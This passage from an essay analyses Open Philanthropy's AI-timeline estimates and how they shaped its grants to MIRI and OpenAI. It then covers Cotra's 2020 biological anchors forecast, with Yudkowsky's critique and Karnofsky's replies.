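Karnofsky thought work on such problems might produce a solution or a step towards one, or clarify what properties people should want in AI systems of any period. He also thought it might build up a community of researchers, which would be difficult without concrete problems for them to work on.

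A year later he emphasized the community more. At a research event held by GiveWell (2017), he said that safety research would become more tractable as powerful AI got closer, and that much of the value of doing it now came from having people who were used to thinking about it. He called the value of ten years of pure safety research, done before any progress in AI's abilities, "quite questionable". This somewhat weakens his timeline-independent answer, because if most of the technical results have to wait for better systems, early work on a distant technology is useful mainly as training.

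### Discounting a cause and choosing a scenario

A funder can use a 10% probability to decide which scenario to aim at, or to discount the value of a whole cause because the money may go towards something that doesn't happen in the period. These two uses can lead to quite different conclusions.

Karnofsky applied a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years" discount to AI when he compared it with reforms of American policy. The organisation had considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but he judged the stakes of AI to be high enough to more than make up for the discount. As a hypothetical example, if a reform were certain to matter and worth $300 billion a year, AI work would, other things being equal, have to be worth more than $3 trillion a year in the cases where it matters, or about 4% of the world economy at the time. That is a small amount for a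 change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The calculation also understates the value of AI work because it leaves out any good the work does after the twenty years.

Choosing which scenario to focus on is a decision about how to spend money within the cause. If the short-timeline scenario has probability p, and a grant does S good in that scenario and L good otherwise, the grant's expected good is pS + (1 − p)L. The short-timeline scenario accounts for more than half of this when S is more than (1 − p)/p times L. At a probability of 10%, the grant must therefore do more than nine times as much good in the short-timeline scenario as it would otherwise.

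Suppose a grant does 20 units of good if transformative AI arrives within twenty years and 2 units if it doesn't. At a 10% chance of arrival, the short-timeline scenario contributes 2 units to the expected value and the other contributes 1.8, so the funder should think mainly about the scenario it expects not to happen. This holds whenever the grant does more than nine times as much good in the short-timeline scenario as in the other. That threshold is very sensitive to the probability, falling to three times at 25% and rising to 99 times at 1%, the figure in which Karnofsky had high confidence.

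A ratio above nine is demanding, and whether it is plausible depends on the grant. Karnofsky gave no figure, but there are reasons to expect money to do more good if transformative AI comes soon. If it is many decades away, other funders and governments have time to notice the problem, and later researchers can study systems that more closely resemble transformative AI. If it arrives by 2036, the few people already working on the problem may make up much of the field. But a short timeline also gives philanthropy less time to have any effect.

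In his 2017 talk, Dewey put more emphasis on the short-timeline scenario than the May post had. He said the staff "increasingly" thought Open Philanthropy could make the biggest difference if timelines were short, and that a "major criterion" for its AI work was whether the work would be useful if somebody developed AGI within the next twenty years or so. A funder can apply this criterion consistently while thinking AGI probably won't be developed that soon. Dewey used "AGI" here, although he gave the 10% for transformative AI, the broader term. If he intended the distinction, the scenario in his criterion was somewhat less likely than the one in his forecast.

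### Work that is useful either way

Karnofsky wanted the organisation to avoid betting on one scenario if it could. One principle in the May post is to support work that could be useful in a variety of ways and scenarios "rather than trying to make precise predictions". He told 80,000 Hours that even twenty years was a very hard period to plan for, since the technology did not exist yet. Instead, he wanted a large field of experts who had already spent their careers thinking about what could go wrong.

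This preference weakens the link between a timeline and any single grant. The table uses invented numbers to compare three imaginary grants of equal cost. The last three columns give each grant's expected good for a funder who thinks the chance of transformative AI within twenty years is 1%, 10% or 30%.

| Grant | Good if within 20 years | Good if later or never | Expected at 1% | Expected at 10% | Expected at 30% |
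|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent fixes for current methods | 20 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Slow theoretical research | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Doctoral fellowships | 15 | 3 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The fellowships are the best choice at any probability of transformative AI from about 7% to about 29%. Two funders whose estimates differed fourfold could therefore make the same grant, and an outsider could not tell from the grant alone which of them had made it. An outsider could infer more from a grant for the urgent fixes or the theoretical research, because the first is the best choice only at a fairly high probability and the second only at a fairly low one.

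Dewey argued for building a field of research on AI risks by comparing two worlds. In one, transformative AI comes as something of a surprise, perhaps early, when few people have spent much of their career on its risks. In the other, professionals have worked on those risks for years and criticised each other's ideas. He considered good outcomes much more likely in the second world and thought it obvious that building such a field could bring benefits over many decades. He also argued that it was among the best ways to prepare for short timelines, because PhD students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills and could start work immediately.

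Dewey was much less sure how to build a field for strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI. Technical research fit naturally into university machine learning departments, where a funder could support professors, students and workshops. Dewey could find no equivalent for strategy, and he called the grants there scattered and experimental. The claim that field building works on either timeline is therefore stronger for technical research.

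Field building also gave the staff something to measure. A funder can't rerun the arrival of transformative AI to see which grants helped, but it can count the researchers in a field and ask advisors how good their work is. A funder can tell from the count whether the field is growing, but not whether it will be ready by 2036. A grant that passes Dewey's twenty-year test may still get most of its value from the scenario in which transformative AI comes later or never. At 10%, the imaginary fellowships get 2.7 of their 4.2 units from that scenario.

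## Grants whose stated reasons used the twenty-year horizon

In two grant writeups, Open Philanthropy cited the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. In August 2016 this was part of its case for giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $500,000 instead of a much larger sum. In March 2017 it was part of its case for giving OpenAI $30 million, far more than it had given any other group working on AI risk.

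### The review of MIRI's research

MIRI, a non-profit founded in 2000, had done technical research full-time only since 2013. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical research into how a reliable AI system should reason. Open Philanthropy found this work especially hard to evaluate, partly because few outsiders were clearly qualified to judge it. It therefore asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from the previous eighteen months.

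Four of the five papers dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to statements that logic already settles but that would take too much computation to check. For example, a computer that has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a 10% chance that the digit is 7. The fifth paper was about reflective reasoning, which a system needs to reason reliably about computations like its own, such as those of a copy of itself.

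Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, another technical advisor, divided up the four results that MIRI had written up, with two advisors reviewing each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. The fifth result, on "logical induction", had not been written up and was still confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, especially how it was supposed to make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a full day to discuss their findings.

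Reviewers mostly considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was the paper on reflective reasoning, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Overall, Open Philanthropy compared the output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy had asked for a sample that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of expanding MIRI than about its whole record.

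MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time for discussion would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having.

### Short timelines as a reason for a smaller grant

The advisors generally did not believe that solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to reach. They did strongly agree that the work was "especially unlikely to be useful" if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning.

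Open Philanthropy did not publish its detailed reasoning, but it is fairly easy to see why both conditions matter. The designers of a deep learning system do not write the rules it reasons by. For a theory of ideal reasoning to make such a system safer, researchers would have to finish the theory and connect it to neural networks, or persuade the field to build something different. Twenty years is not much time to do either, but the objection is much weaker if transformative AI takes sixty years or comes from a method nobody has invented yet.

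Open Philanthropy considered a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. The staff turned it down because MIRI had made limited progress and because the research seemed to have little potential compared with other work they could support. The point about short timelines bears only on the second reason, which the staff called "particularly tentative". It was only part of the case for that reason, since the advisors also doubted that the research was crucial on any timeline.

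A simple discount for short timelines would not have made much difference either. If the research were worthless in the short-timeline scenario and equally useful in all others, a 10% chance of that scenario would reduce its expected value by only a tenth, which is too small a reduction to justify offering only a third of the money. The objection is serious only for a funder who gives the short-timeline scenario extra weight, as Dewey did in his 2017 talk. The staff may already have been thinking this way in August 2016, though they did not say so in the writeup.

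Three of the four advisors, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, had been Karnofsky's main sources for the 10% estimate three months earlier, so much the same group judged how likely the short-timeline scenario was and how useful MIRI's research would be in it. The advisors also had their own research programme. As MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant, all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning systems, and Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding related work. Their knowledge of deep learning qualified them to judge whether a theory would apply to it, but it is not surprising that they preferred research on the systems they knew. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, which Open Philanthropy took as a possible sign that he understood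 something the others didn't.

### Why MIRI still received $500,000

The staff thought they could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000, similar to what they expected to recommend for strong academic researchers, to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

Several of the reasons Open Philanthropy's staff gave were hedges against being wrong about MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and it was less likely than most groups to attract traditional funders. It also thought catastrophic accidents unusually likely, and Open Philanthropy's staff wanted some people in the field to look for ways standard approaches could fail. Other reasons were based on what MIRI had already done. It had been early to describe in detail the value alignment problem, roughly the problem of giving an AI system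 goals that match what people want, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

One reason that bears on timing is MIRI's announcement in May 2016 that it would spend a significant fraction of its time on designing safe systems descended from existing machine learning methods. This work could be useful in the scenario where Agent Foundations looked weakest. Open Philanthropy had not reviewed the work thoroughly, because very little of it existed. It was also not confident that MIRI would do the work well, since only one recent hire had much practical experience of machine learning. Still, the grant could pay for either programme, so it was not tied to the research that the advisors had discounted.

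MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and their criticisms generally reasonable, though it thought some would take a longer conversation to resolve. It defended its progress by pointing out that two of the papers that reviewers had considered unimportant led directly to logical induction, which MIRI thought a more significant result. In the announcement, MIRI did not answer the point about short timelines.

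### The 2017 renewal

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had turned down fourteen months earlier. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called it by far the largest contribution the institute had received.

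Open Philanthropy's staff gave two main reasons for renewing the grant sooner than planned. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made several more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left the staff sceptical of the research, but the staff were now more confident that it had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which is enough for a hits-based funder.

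Neither reason concerns timelines. A good review of logical induction answers the complaint about progress, but it does not show that anyone could apply the theory to deep learning by 2036. The staff did not report that the advisors had changed their minds about that. As far as an outsider can tell, the objection was still as strong when MIRI received most of the funding it had been refused, so the objection had probably not been decisive in 2016.

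Another possible explanation is that Open Philanthropy had made its grant to OpenAI by October 2017 and so may have felt free to support some research that would produce results only on a longer timeline, though nothing in the writeup confirms this. Open Philanthropy seems to have based the size of the grant on MIRI's budget, about half of which it now aimed to provide. When it later added $2,652,500 over two years, it saw much the same pros and cons, and a committee set the amount.

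### The case for the OpenAI grant

OpenAI was a non-profit less than two years old that spent most of its effort on advancing AI research. It first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed $10 million a year for three years in general support, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the money would probably do some good on its own, but their case for the grant depended on what they could achieve through the partnership.

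Open Philanthropy wanted to be closely involved with a group in industry that employed top researchers, was advancing the state of the art and was explicitly trying to build transformative AI. Based largely on its technical advisors' views, it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. A partnership could make safety research more respectable, give people somewhere to do it, and help shape policy discussions if transformative AI began to look close.

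Open Philanthropy's staff used the twenty-year horizon to explain why the grant to OpenAI was so large. Most of the grant's expected benefits would be worth having on any timeline. The staff thought it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate their full thinking, but they offered a few notes. In one, they argued that AI risk would be disproportionately important as a cause if transformative AI came sooner than expected, "within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner". In that case, they thought, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence over events than organisations that only try to reduce risks and do not advance the state of the art. MIRI is one such organisation.

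The words "sooner than expected" are the closest the staff came to a forecast in the writeup. They imply that Open Philanthropy expected transformative AI to take more than twenty years. That is consistent with Karnofsky's estimate of "at least 10%" for its arrival within twenty years, but equally consistent with a probability of 30% or 40%.

The second step is plausible because a leading laboratory has less time to fall behind if transformative AI comes early. If it took sixty years to arrive, OpenAI might by then matter as little as most computer makers of the 1950s do now.

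The argument also depends heavily on a third step, that a board seat would change OpenAI's behaviour for the better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of early arrival, a 60% chance that OpenAI would then be central, and a 5% chance that the partnership would in that case improve the outcome. The chance that the grant improves the outcome in this way is 10% × 60% × 5%, or 0.3%, so a grant of $30 million breaks even if the improvement is worth $10 billion. If the chance of early arrival is only 1%, the improvement has to be worth $100 billion, which is still small compared with the damage from a global catastrophe.

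So the argument would still hold if the timeline probability were ten times lower. But if the partnership were equally likely to improve or worsen the outcome, and by the same amount, its expected benefit would be zero at any timeline probability. The argument therefore depended less on the timeline probability, which Open Philanthropy had worked hardest to estimate in 2016, than on a judgement about one organisation and its board.

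### Planning ten years ahead

In the next note, the staff wrote that predicting or planning ten or more years ahead was very hard. They concluded that working closely with OpenAI was better than funding any particular line of research, because it would let them understand and react to a wide variety of situations. They gave the same reason for Open Philanthropy's field building.

The claim that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived by 2037 is in slight tension with the preceding note, because the claim is a prediction about up to twenty years ahead. However, the prediction is cautious and does not commit anyone to a detailed plan.

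A bigger difficulty is that the grant lasted only three years. If transformative AI arrives within twenty years, and is equally likely to arrive in each of them, the chance that it arrives during the grant is only 15%. If it arrives later, any benefit would have to come from something that outlasted the money, such as a renewed partnership or a change in OpenAI's rules. The staff planned a more thorough review at the end of the grant. Their list of questions for the review included whether OpenAI was still one of the few groups likely to make progress towards transformative AI, and whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, but not whether timelines had changed.

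Karnofsky made another connection between short timelines and planning on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He said that almost nothing one does to improve the long-run future makes sense by default, because it is so hard to understand. AI was an exception for him partly because it looked likely enough to come soon, and if it did, people might be able to do things with predictable effects. On this view, a funder has a reason to concentrate on early arrival even if the stakes are the same whenever AI arrives. But according to the 2017 writeup, plans become very unreliable after ten years, so this reason applies best to the "perhaps even sooner" cases.

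### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed in the writeup that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These ties affect the judgement that OpenAI would be important. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisors to judge which laboratories were ahead, and two of those advisors worked for OpenAI, one of the laboratories it picked. Staff also consulted other people about the grant, including some at safety organisations and other AI laboratories.

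Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI's importance was sound. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host still named OpenAI among the few leading companies. It is harder to check how existing relationships between the two staffs affected the partnership. Open Philanthropy reasonably expected them to make communication easier, but friendship can also make it harder to oppose people, as a board member responsible for safety may have to.

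### One scenario with opposite effects

Early arrival of transformative AI would make MIRI's theoretical research look less useful and OpenAI look more important. All else equal, a funder who comes to think early arrival is more likely should therefore move money from MIRI to OpenAI.

Both judgements depend on how transformative AI is built as well as when. The advisors said so in MIRI's case, where their consensus covered only transformative AI that came "through deep-learning methods". Open Philanthropy added no such condition in OpenAI's case, but its judgement needs one. If somebody builds transformative AI in fifteen years with a method that nobody at OpenAI has worked on, OpenAI may have little influence over it, and a general theory of reasoning might be worth more than experience with neural networks.

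Open Philanthropy gave no probability in either writeup, so a reader cannot tell how much weight the staff put on early arrival.

The difference between $500,000 and $10 million a year is also a poor measure of how much weight Open Philanthropy gave the scenario. MIRI's entire budget was about $2 million a year, so it could not have used a grant of OpenAI's size. Open Philanthropy often hesitated to provide too large a share of any organisation's funding, and OpenAI had other large donors.

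### Later judgments of the OpenAI grant

Some people thought $30 million was a surprisingly low price for the board seat, since it was only about 3% of the money OpenAI would eventually have. Soon after the grant, Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the low price was a bad sign. If the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's backing for it as a safety venture. This objection is stronger if the staff were right about OpenAI's importance, because a reputation for safety is more valuable to a laboratory that may soon build transformative AI.

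Critics also worried that the grant helped OpenAI advance AI faster. A funder that pays for a seat on a leading laboratory's board because AI may come soon could make it come sooner, leaving everyone else less time to prepare. Open Philanthropy did not discuss this risk in the 2017 writeup.

The size of the grant's effect is uncertain. In an online discussion, *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, a commenter who had talked the decision over with Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised money and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its other donors would have promised more. Another participant replied that research on groundbreaking models is unpredictable, and that a laboratory with less money can afford fewer failed experiments before it has something to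 show investors. Both points are reasonable, but the second matters less if OpenAI could have called on its other donors, who according to the discussion had pledged up to $1 billion.

Karnofsky answered the critics on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called the claim that OpenAI was a negative force overall "highly debatable". He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company that would have existed in its place. He also said people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, since much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

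There is little public evidence about what the board seat achieved. According to the online discussion, Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but it is hard to establish what would have happened without him. He had left the board by November 2023, when it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not keep him out. If a majority of the board could not uphold that decision, one seat probably gave less influence in a crisis than it had seemed to in 2017.

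Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had become less positive about unusual governance arrangements at AI companies. He had been very keen on them, partly because so little else in AI seemed both tangible and likely to do good. He now put more weight on the risk that they go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash, though he did not call them useless. He was talking about AI companies in general, and he had a personal stake because he worked at Anthropic, which his wife had co-founded and which competes with OpenAI. He told listeners not to trust people at AI companies, including him, without considering their incentives.

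## The 2020 biological anchors draft

In September 2020 Cotra posted *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report of over 200 pages with a quantitative model attached. Anyone could recalculate its forecast, whereas outsiders could not check most of Karnofsky's case for his 2016 estimate because it came from private conversations. A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology, such as the computation done by a human brain. Cotra used several of them to guess how much computation it would take to train transformative AI.

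In the post that announced the draft, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), Cotra asked for comments and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". She had written most of the text before July and had not fully dealt with the feedback since. She also asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She later wrote in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) that the model's results, which had a median of about 2050, had roughly matched what she believed all things considered, but that her answers varied a lot from day to day.

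### What the model forecasts

Cotra's proxy for the arrival of transformative AI was the date when a developer could first afford the computation to train a single "transformative model". Many running copies of that model would together produce the transformative effect. She measured the training computation in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

In a 2022 summary of the draft, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explained why Ajeya Cotra had concentrated on computation. Many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got faster computers. Larger training runs had also produced fairly regular improvements. And computation is much easier to measure than ideas or data.

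The forecast then depends on how much computation is needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods and how much the richest developer could buy in each later year, with an allowance for better methods. The forecast date is the year in which the two amounts meet.

### From a brain to a training run

Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated the brain's computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods was to count signals. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives on average 0.1 to 1 signals per second. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the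 brain, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, or 10^16. Karnofsky explained in his 2021 summary of her method that the extra factor allows for the possibility that artificial networks are less efficient than brains.

These figures are for running a mind for one second. Training one takes far more computation because the model has to work through a huge number of examples. The blogger Scott Alexander explained this step in round numbers in *Biological Anchors* (Alexander 2022). If each parameter (an adjustable number inside a neural network) accounts for about ten operations, the model has about 10^15 parameters, roughly ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020. Cotra extrapolated from past machine learning projects to estimate that training a network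 of that size would take about H × 10^30 FLOP.

H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data a model must process to show whether a small change has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word of a text, but might take years for one that learns to run companies. Cotra measured H in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, or about three or four words for a language model.

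Nobody knows what H should be for transformative AI. A model trained only to add one good sentence at a time could write a whole essay, which looks like a long task, by repeating the short one. It matters a great deal whether scientific research can be split up this way, because H multiplies the whole cost. Cotra called H her largest source of uncertainty, and according to Karnofsky the technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of the analysis.

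### The six anchors

Cotra based three anchors on neural networks, each with a different range for the effective horizon length (H), and added three that use biology differently. She weighted each anchor by her probability that it was the right guide to the training computation required.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
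| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

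The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

The lifetime anchor assumes that training a transformative model would take about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 32 years (about a billion seconds), only a few times more than the 3 × 10^23 used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised her median to 10^28 because engineers' first versions usually perform worse than nature's equivalents, and because the unadjusted figure implied that past training runs had stood a good chance of producing transformative AI, which was plainly false.

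For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated natural selection as a search that eventually produced the human brain. She assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The genome anchor is also based on evolution, but assumes programmers can search far more efficiently. It needs long horizons, because a set of genes can be judged only after an animal has lived with it.

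The anchors' median compute estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude, but the medium-horizon anchor largely determines the median date. This is because the total weight, added from the lowest estimate to the highest, passes 50% at that anchor.

### Prices, algorithms and budgets

Cotra extended three trends to find out when somebody could pay.

Ajeya Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, starting from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, and level off after a millionfold improvement. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor and every two to three years for the others. The total reduction was limited to a factor of about 100 for the lifetime anchor, and the limit varied among the other anchors. She forecast that the cost of the most expensive training run would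 rise rapidly from 2020 to reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based that limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on her estimate of algorithmic progress and had given it less thought than any other main component. Her chief source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify photographs. It found that the computation needed to match the best program of 2012 fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative models because researchers had been competing to classify photographs, a narrow task with a clear score, and nobody could yet compete directly to reduce the computation a transformative model would need. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision,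 language and movement. She added that some readers would think it more reasonable to assume faster progress than the study found.

### Turning a requirement into a year

Under the medium-horizon anchor, training a transformative model would take 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that would have cost $300,000 trillion in 2020, far more than all the wealth in the world.

The table projects that requirement forward using Cotra's assumptions that better algorithms halve it every three years and that the US economy, at $21 trillion in 2020, grows by 3% a year. Under these assumptions, the 1% limit takes effect in about 2042.

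| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP a developer can buy | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | 6 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | 1 × 10^20 | $440 billion | 5 × 10^31 | 9 × 10^31 |
| 2047 | 1.8 × 10^20 | $470 billion | 8 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^31 |

The two quantities cross in 2046. The same arithmetic gives 2038 for the short-horizon anchor and 2057 for the long-horizon one, if algorithms have not reached their ceiling by then.

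A compute requirement 100,000 times larger delays the forecast date by only 19 years, because the amount of compute a developer can buy grows exponentially. Errors about the brain therefore have a fairly small effect on the forecast. It is much more sensitive to errors in the growth rates, which compound every year.

### The results

Cotra's full model gives each anchor a probability distribution instead of a single number, and combines the distributions by weight. According to Epoch AI, this produced a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

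The chance reaches 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded this to 2050 because 2052 would suggest more precision than she had. Some sources therefore give 2052 and others 2050 for the same estimate, and a commenter on *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), a critical review of Karnofsky's later forecasts, read that estimate as 2053 from her spreadsheet.

She also gave the most conservative and most aggressive answers that she thought a person could defend.

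| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The outer columns are not a formal confidence interval. They record how far Cotra thought reasonable people could move the inputs.

Cotra had picked 2036 to test Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10%. Her best guess, 18% in the draft and about 15% when she looked back in 2022, supports that estimate. Her conservative figure of 2% does not, though it is above the 1% minimum in which he had expressed high confidence. Someone who accepted Cotra's whole framework could therefore still have rejected the 2016 estimate.

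All these figures concern when transformative AI would become affordable to train, and Cotra expected its actual arrival to differ meaningfully from that. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the next few years, because developers might have enough computing power but lack the data, testing or regulatory approval. She thought they were too low for dates more than about fifty years away, because by then somebody would probably have found an entirely different route. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors were fairly confident that her probabilities were generally on the low side, partly because these advisors gave more weight to the anchors that required less computation.

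### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021). Most of it is a dialogue between Yudkowsky and a series of forecasters. The last is a character called OpenPhil, who introduces the draft as a report that its leadership takes "Very Seriously". That introduction omits Cotra's disclaimer about the institutional view.

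Yudkowsky's central point is that the computation needed to build a mind depends on how much the builders know. The date of arrival therefore depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers understand, and how much computing power it takes to build a mind at each level of understanding. Forecasters can chart only the first, and in his view they can learn almost nothing about the other two from biology. Evolution needed a certain amount of computation to produce a brain by its own strange methods, and engineers will use different ones.

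Yudkowsky likened forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. People see at once that the energy forecast is absurd because they know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody understands the details.

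The parallel is a stronger objection to the lifetime and evolution anchors than to the neural network anchors. For the neural network anchors, Cotra used the brain to choose a size of network, then used the record of real networks to estimate how much compute it would take to train one that size. That record is evidence about machines, but it came from models thousands of times smaller, and the choice of size still came from biology.

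Yudkowsky also argued that such an estimate will predictably be too high, because it is based on the most efficient way to build a mind known today, and the computing power required can only fall as knowledge accumulates. The dialogue's OpenPhil replies that the model already includes algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky answers that if better algorithms only halve the computing power needed every two to three years, somebody with the techniques of 2006 could have matched the AlphaGo of 2016 by using just 8 to 16 times as much. He didn't find that believable, since in 2006 researchers had barely learned to train networks with several layers.

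I think this was the best argument in the piece.

It identifies a particular input and the direction of its error, and gives a reason anyone could check against the history of the field.

Yudkowsky's last complaint was about the date itself. According to a half-joking rule that he credits to the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and 2050 was exactly thirty years from 2020. He suspected that Cotra's adjustable inputs had allowed a psychologically comfortable answer. There is some evidence that the inputs left a lot of room, since one reader who changed each parameter in the spreadsheet to match their own views got a median of about 2030.

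### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky (2021) had already answered some of this a few weeks earlier in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the weaknesses sceptics had pointed out to him. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one giant training run on very long tasks. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become less narrow. He also agreed that computing power was probably not the only obstacle.

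Karnofsky valued the method because it could set loose limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Climate modelers try to include every major influence on temperature so that they can pinpoint a value. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, but it does show when a lack of computing power would no longer plausibly explain a failure to build such AI. She projected that by 2060 developers could afford nearly any training run that anyone had suggested might be necessary, and that by 2100 they could afford as many computations as all the animals in history had performed. Karnofsky thought it would be at least mildly surprising if nobody had succeeded by 2060, and more surprising if nobody had by 2100.

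When he replied to Yudkowsky directly, he added that Cotra had not assumed that deep learning would be the winning method. Her argument was that once a developer can afford one workable route, somebody will probably take that route or a cheaper one. He was therefore conceding that a new and cheaper method would make the forecast too late, though not irrelevant. His reply deals fairly well with the charge that she had ignored new methods, but if the calculation gives something like a latest plausible date, it is odd to use its midpoint as a median. Cotra had considered this and judged that the reasons to expect a later date roughly cancelled the reasons to expect an earlier one, so the published median depended on that informal judgement as well as on the arithmetic.

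Yudkowsky did not accept the limit either, because he doubted that the approach would work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. If so, being able to afford the training run would prove nothing. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the existing architecture was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. Events since then have supported Karnofsky's view, although developers have also added techniques that GPT-3 lacked.

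Karnofsky responded to the thirty-year rule by pointing out that his own median was forty years away and that several people who had used the same analysis had medians of fifteen years or less. He also defended the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 forecast of strong AI by about 2010 was Yudkowsky's first example of the mistake. Karnofsky thought that even if Moravec was wrong by a few decades, he had done much better than the many people who assumed that nothing of the kind was anywhere near. That is a low standard for a forecast, but a reasonable one for a funder mainly deciding whether to take the possibility seriously.

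### Cotra's revisions

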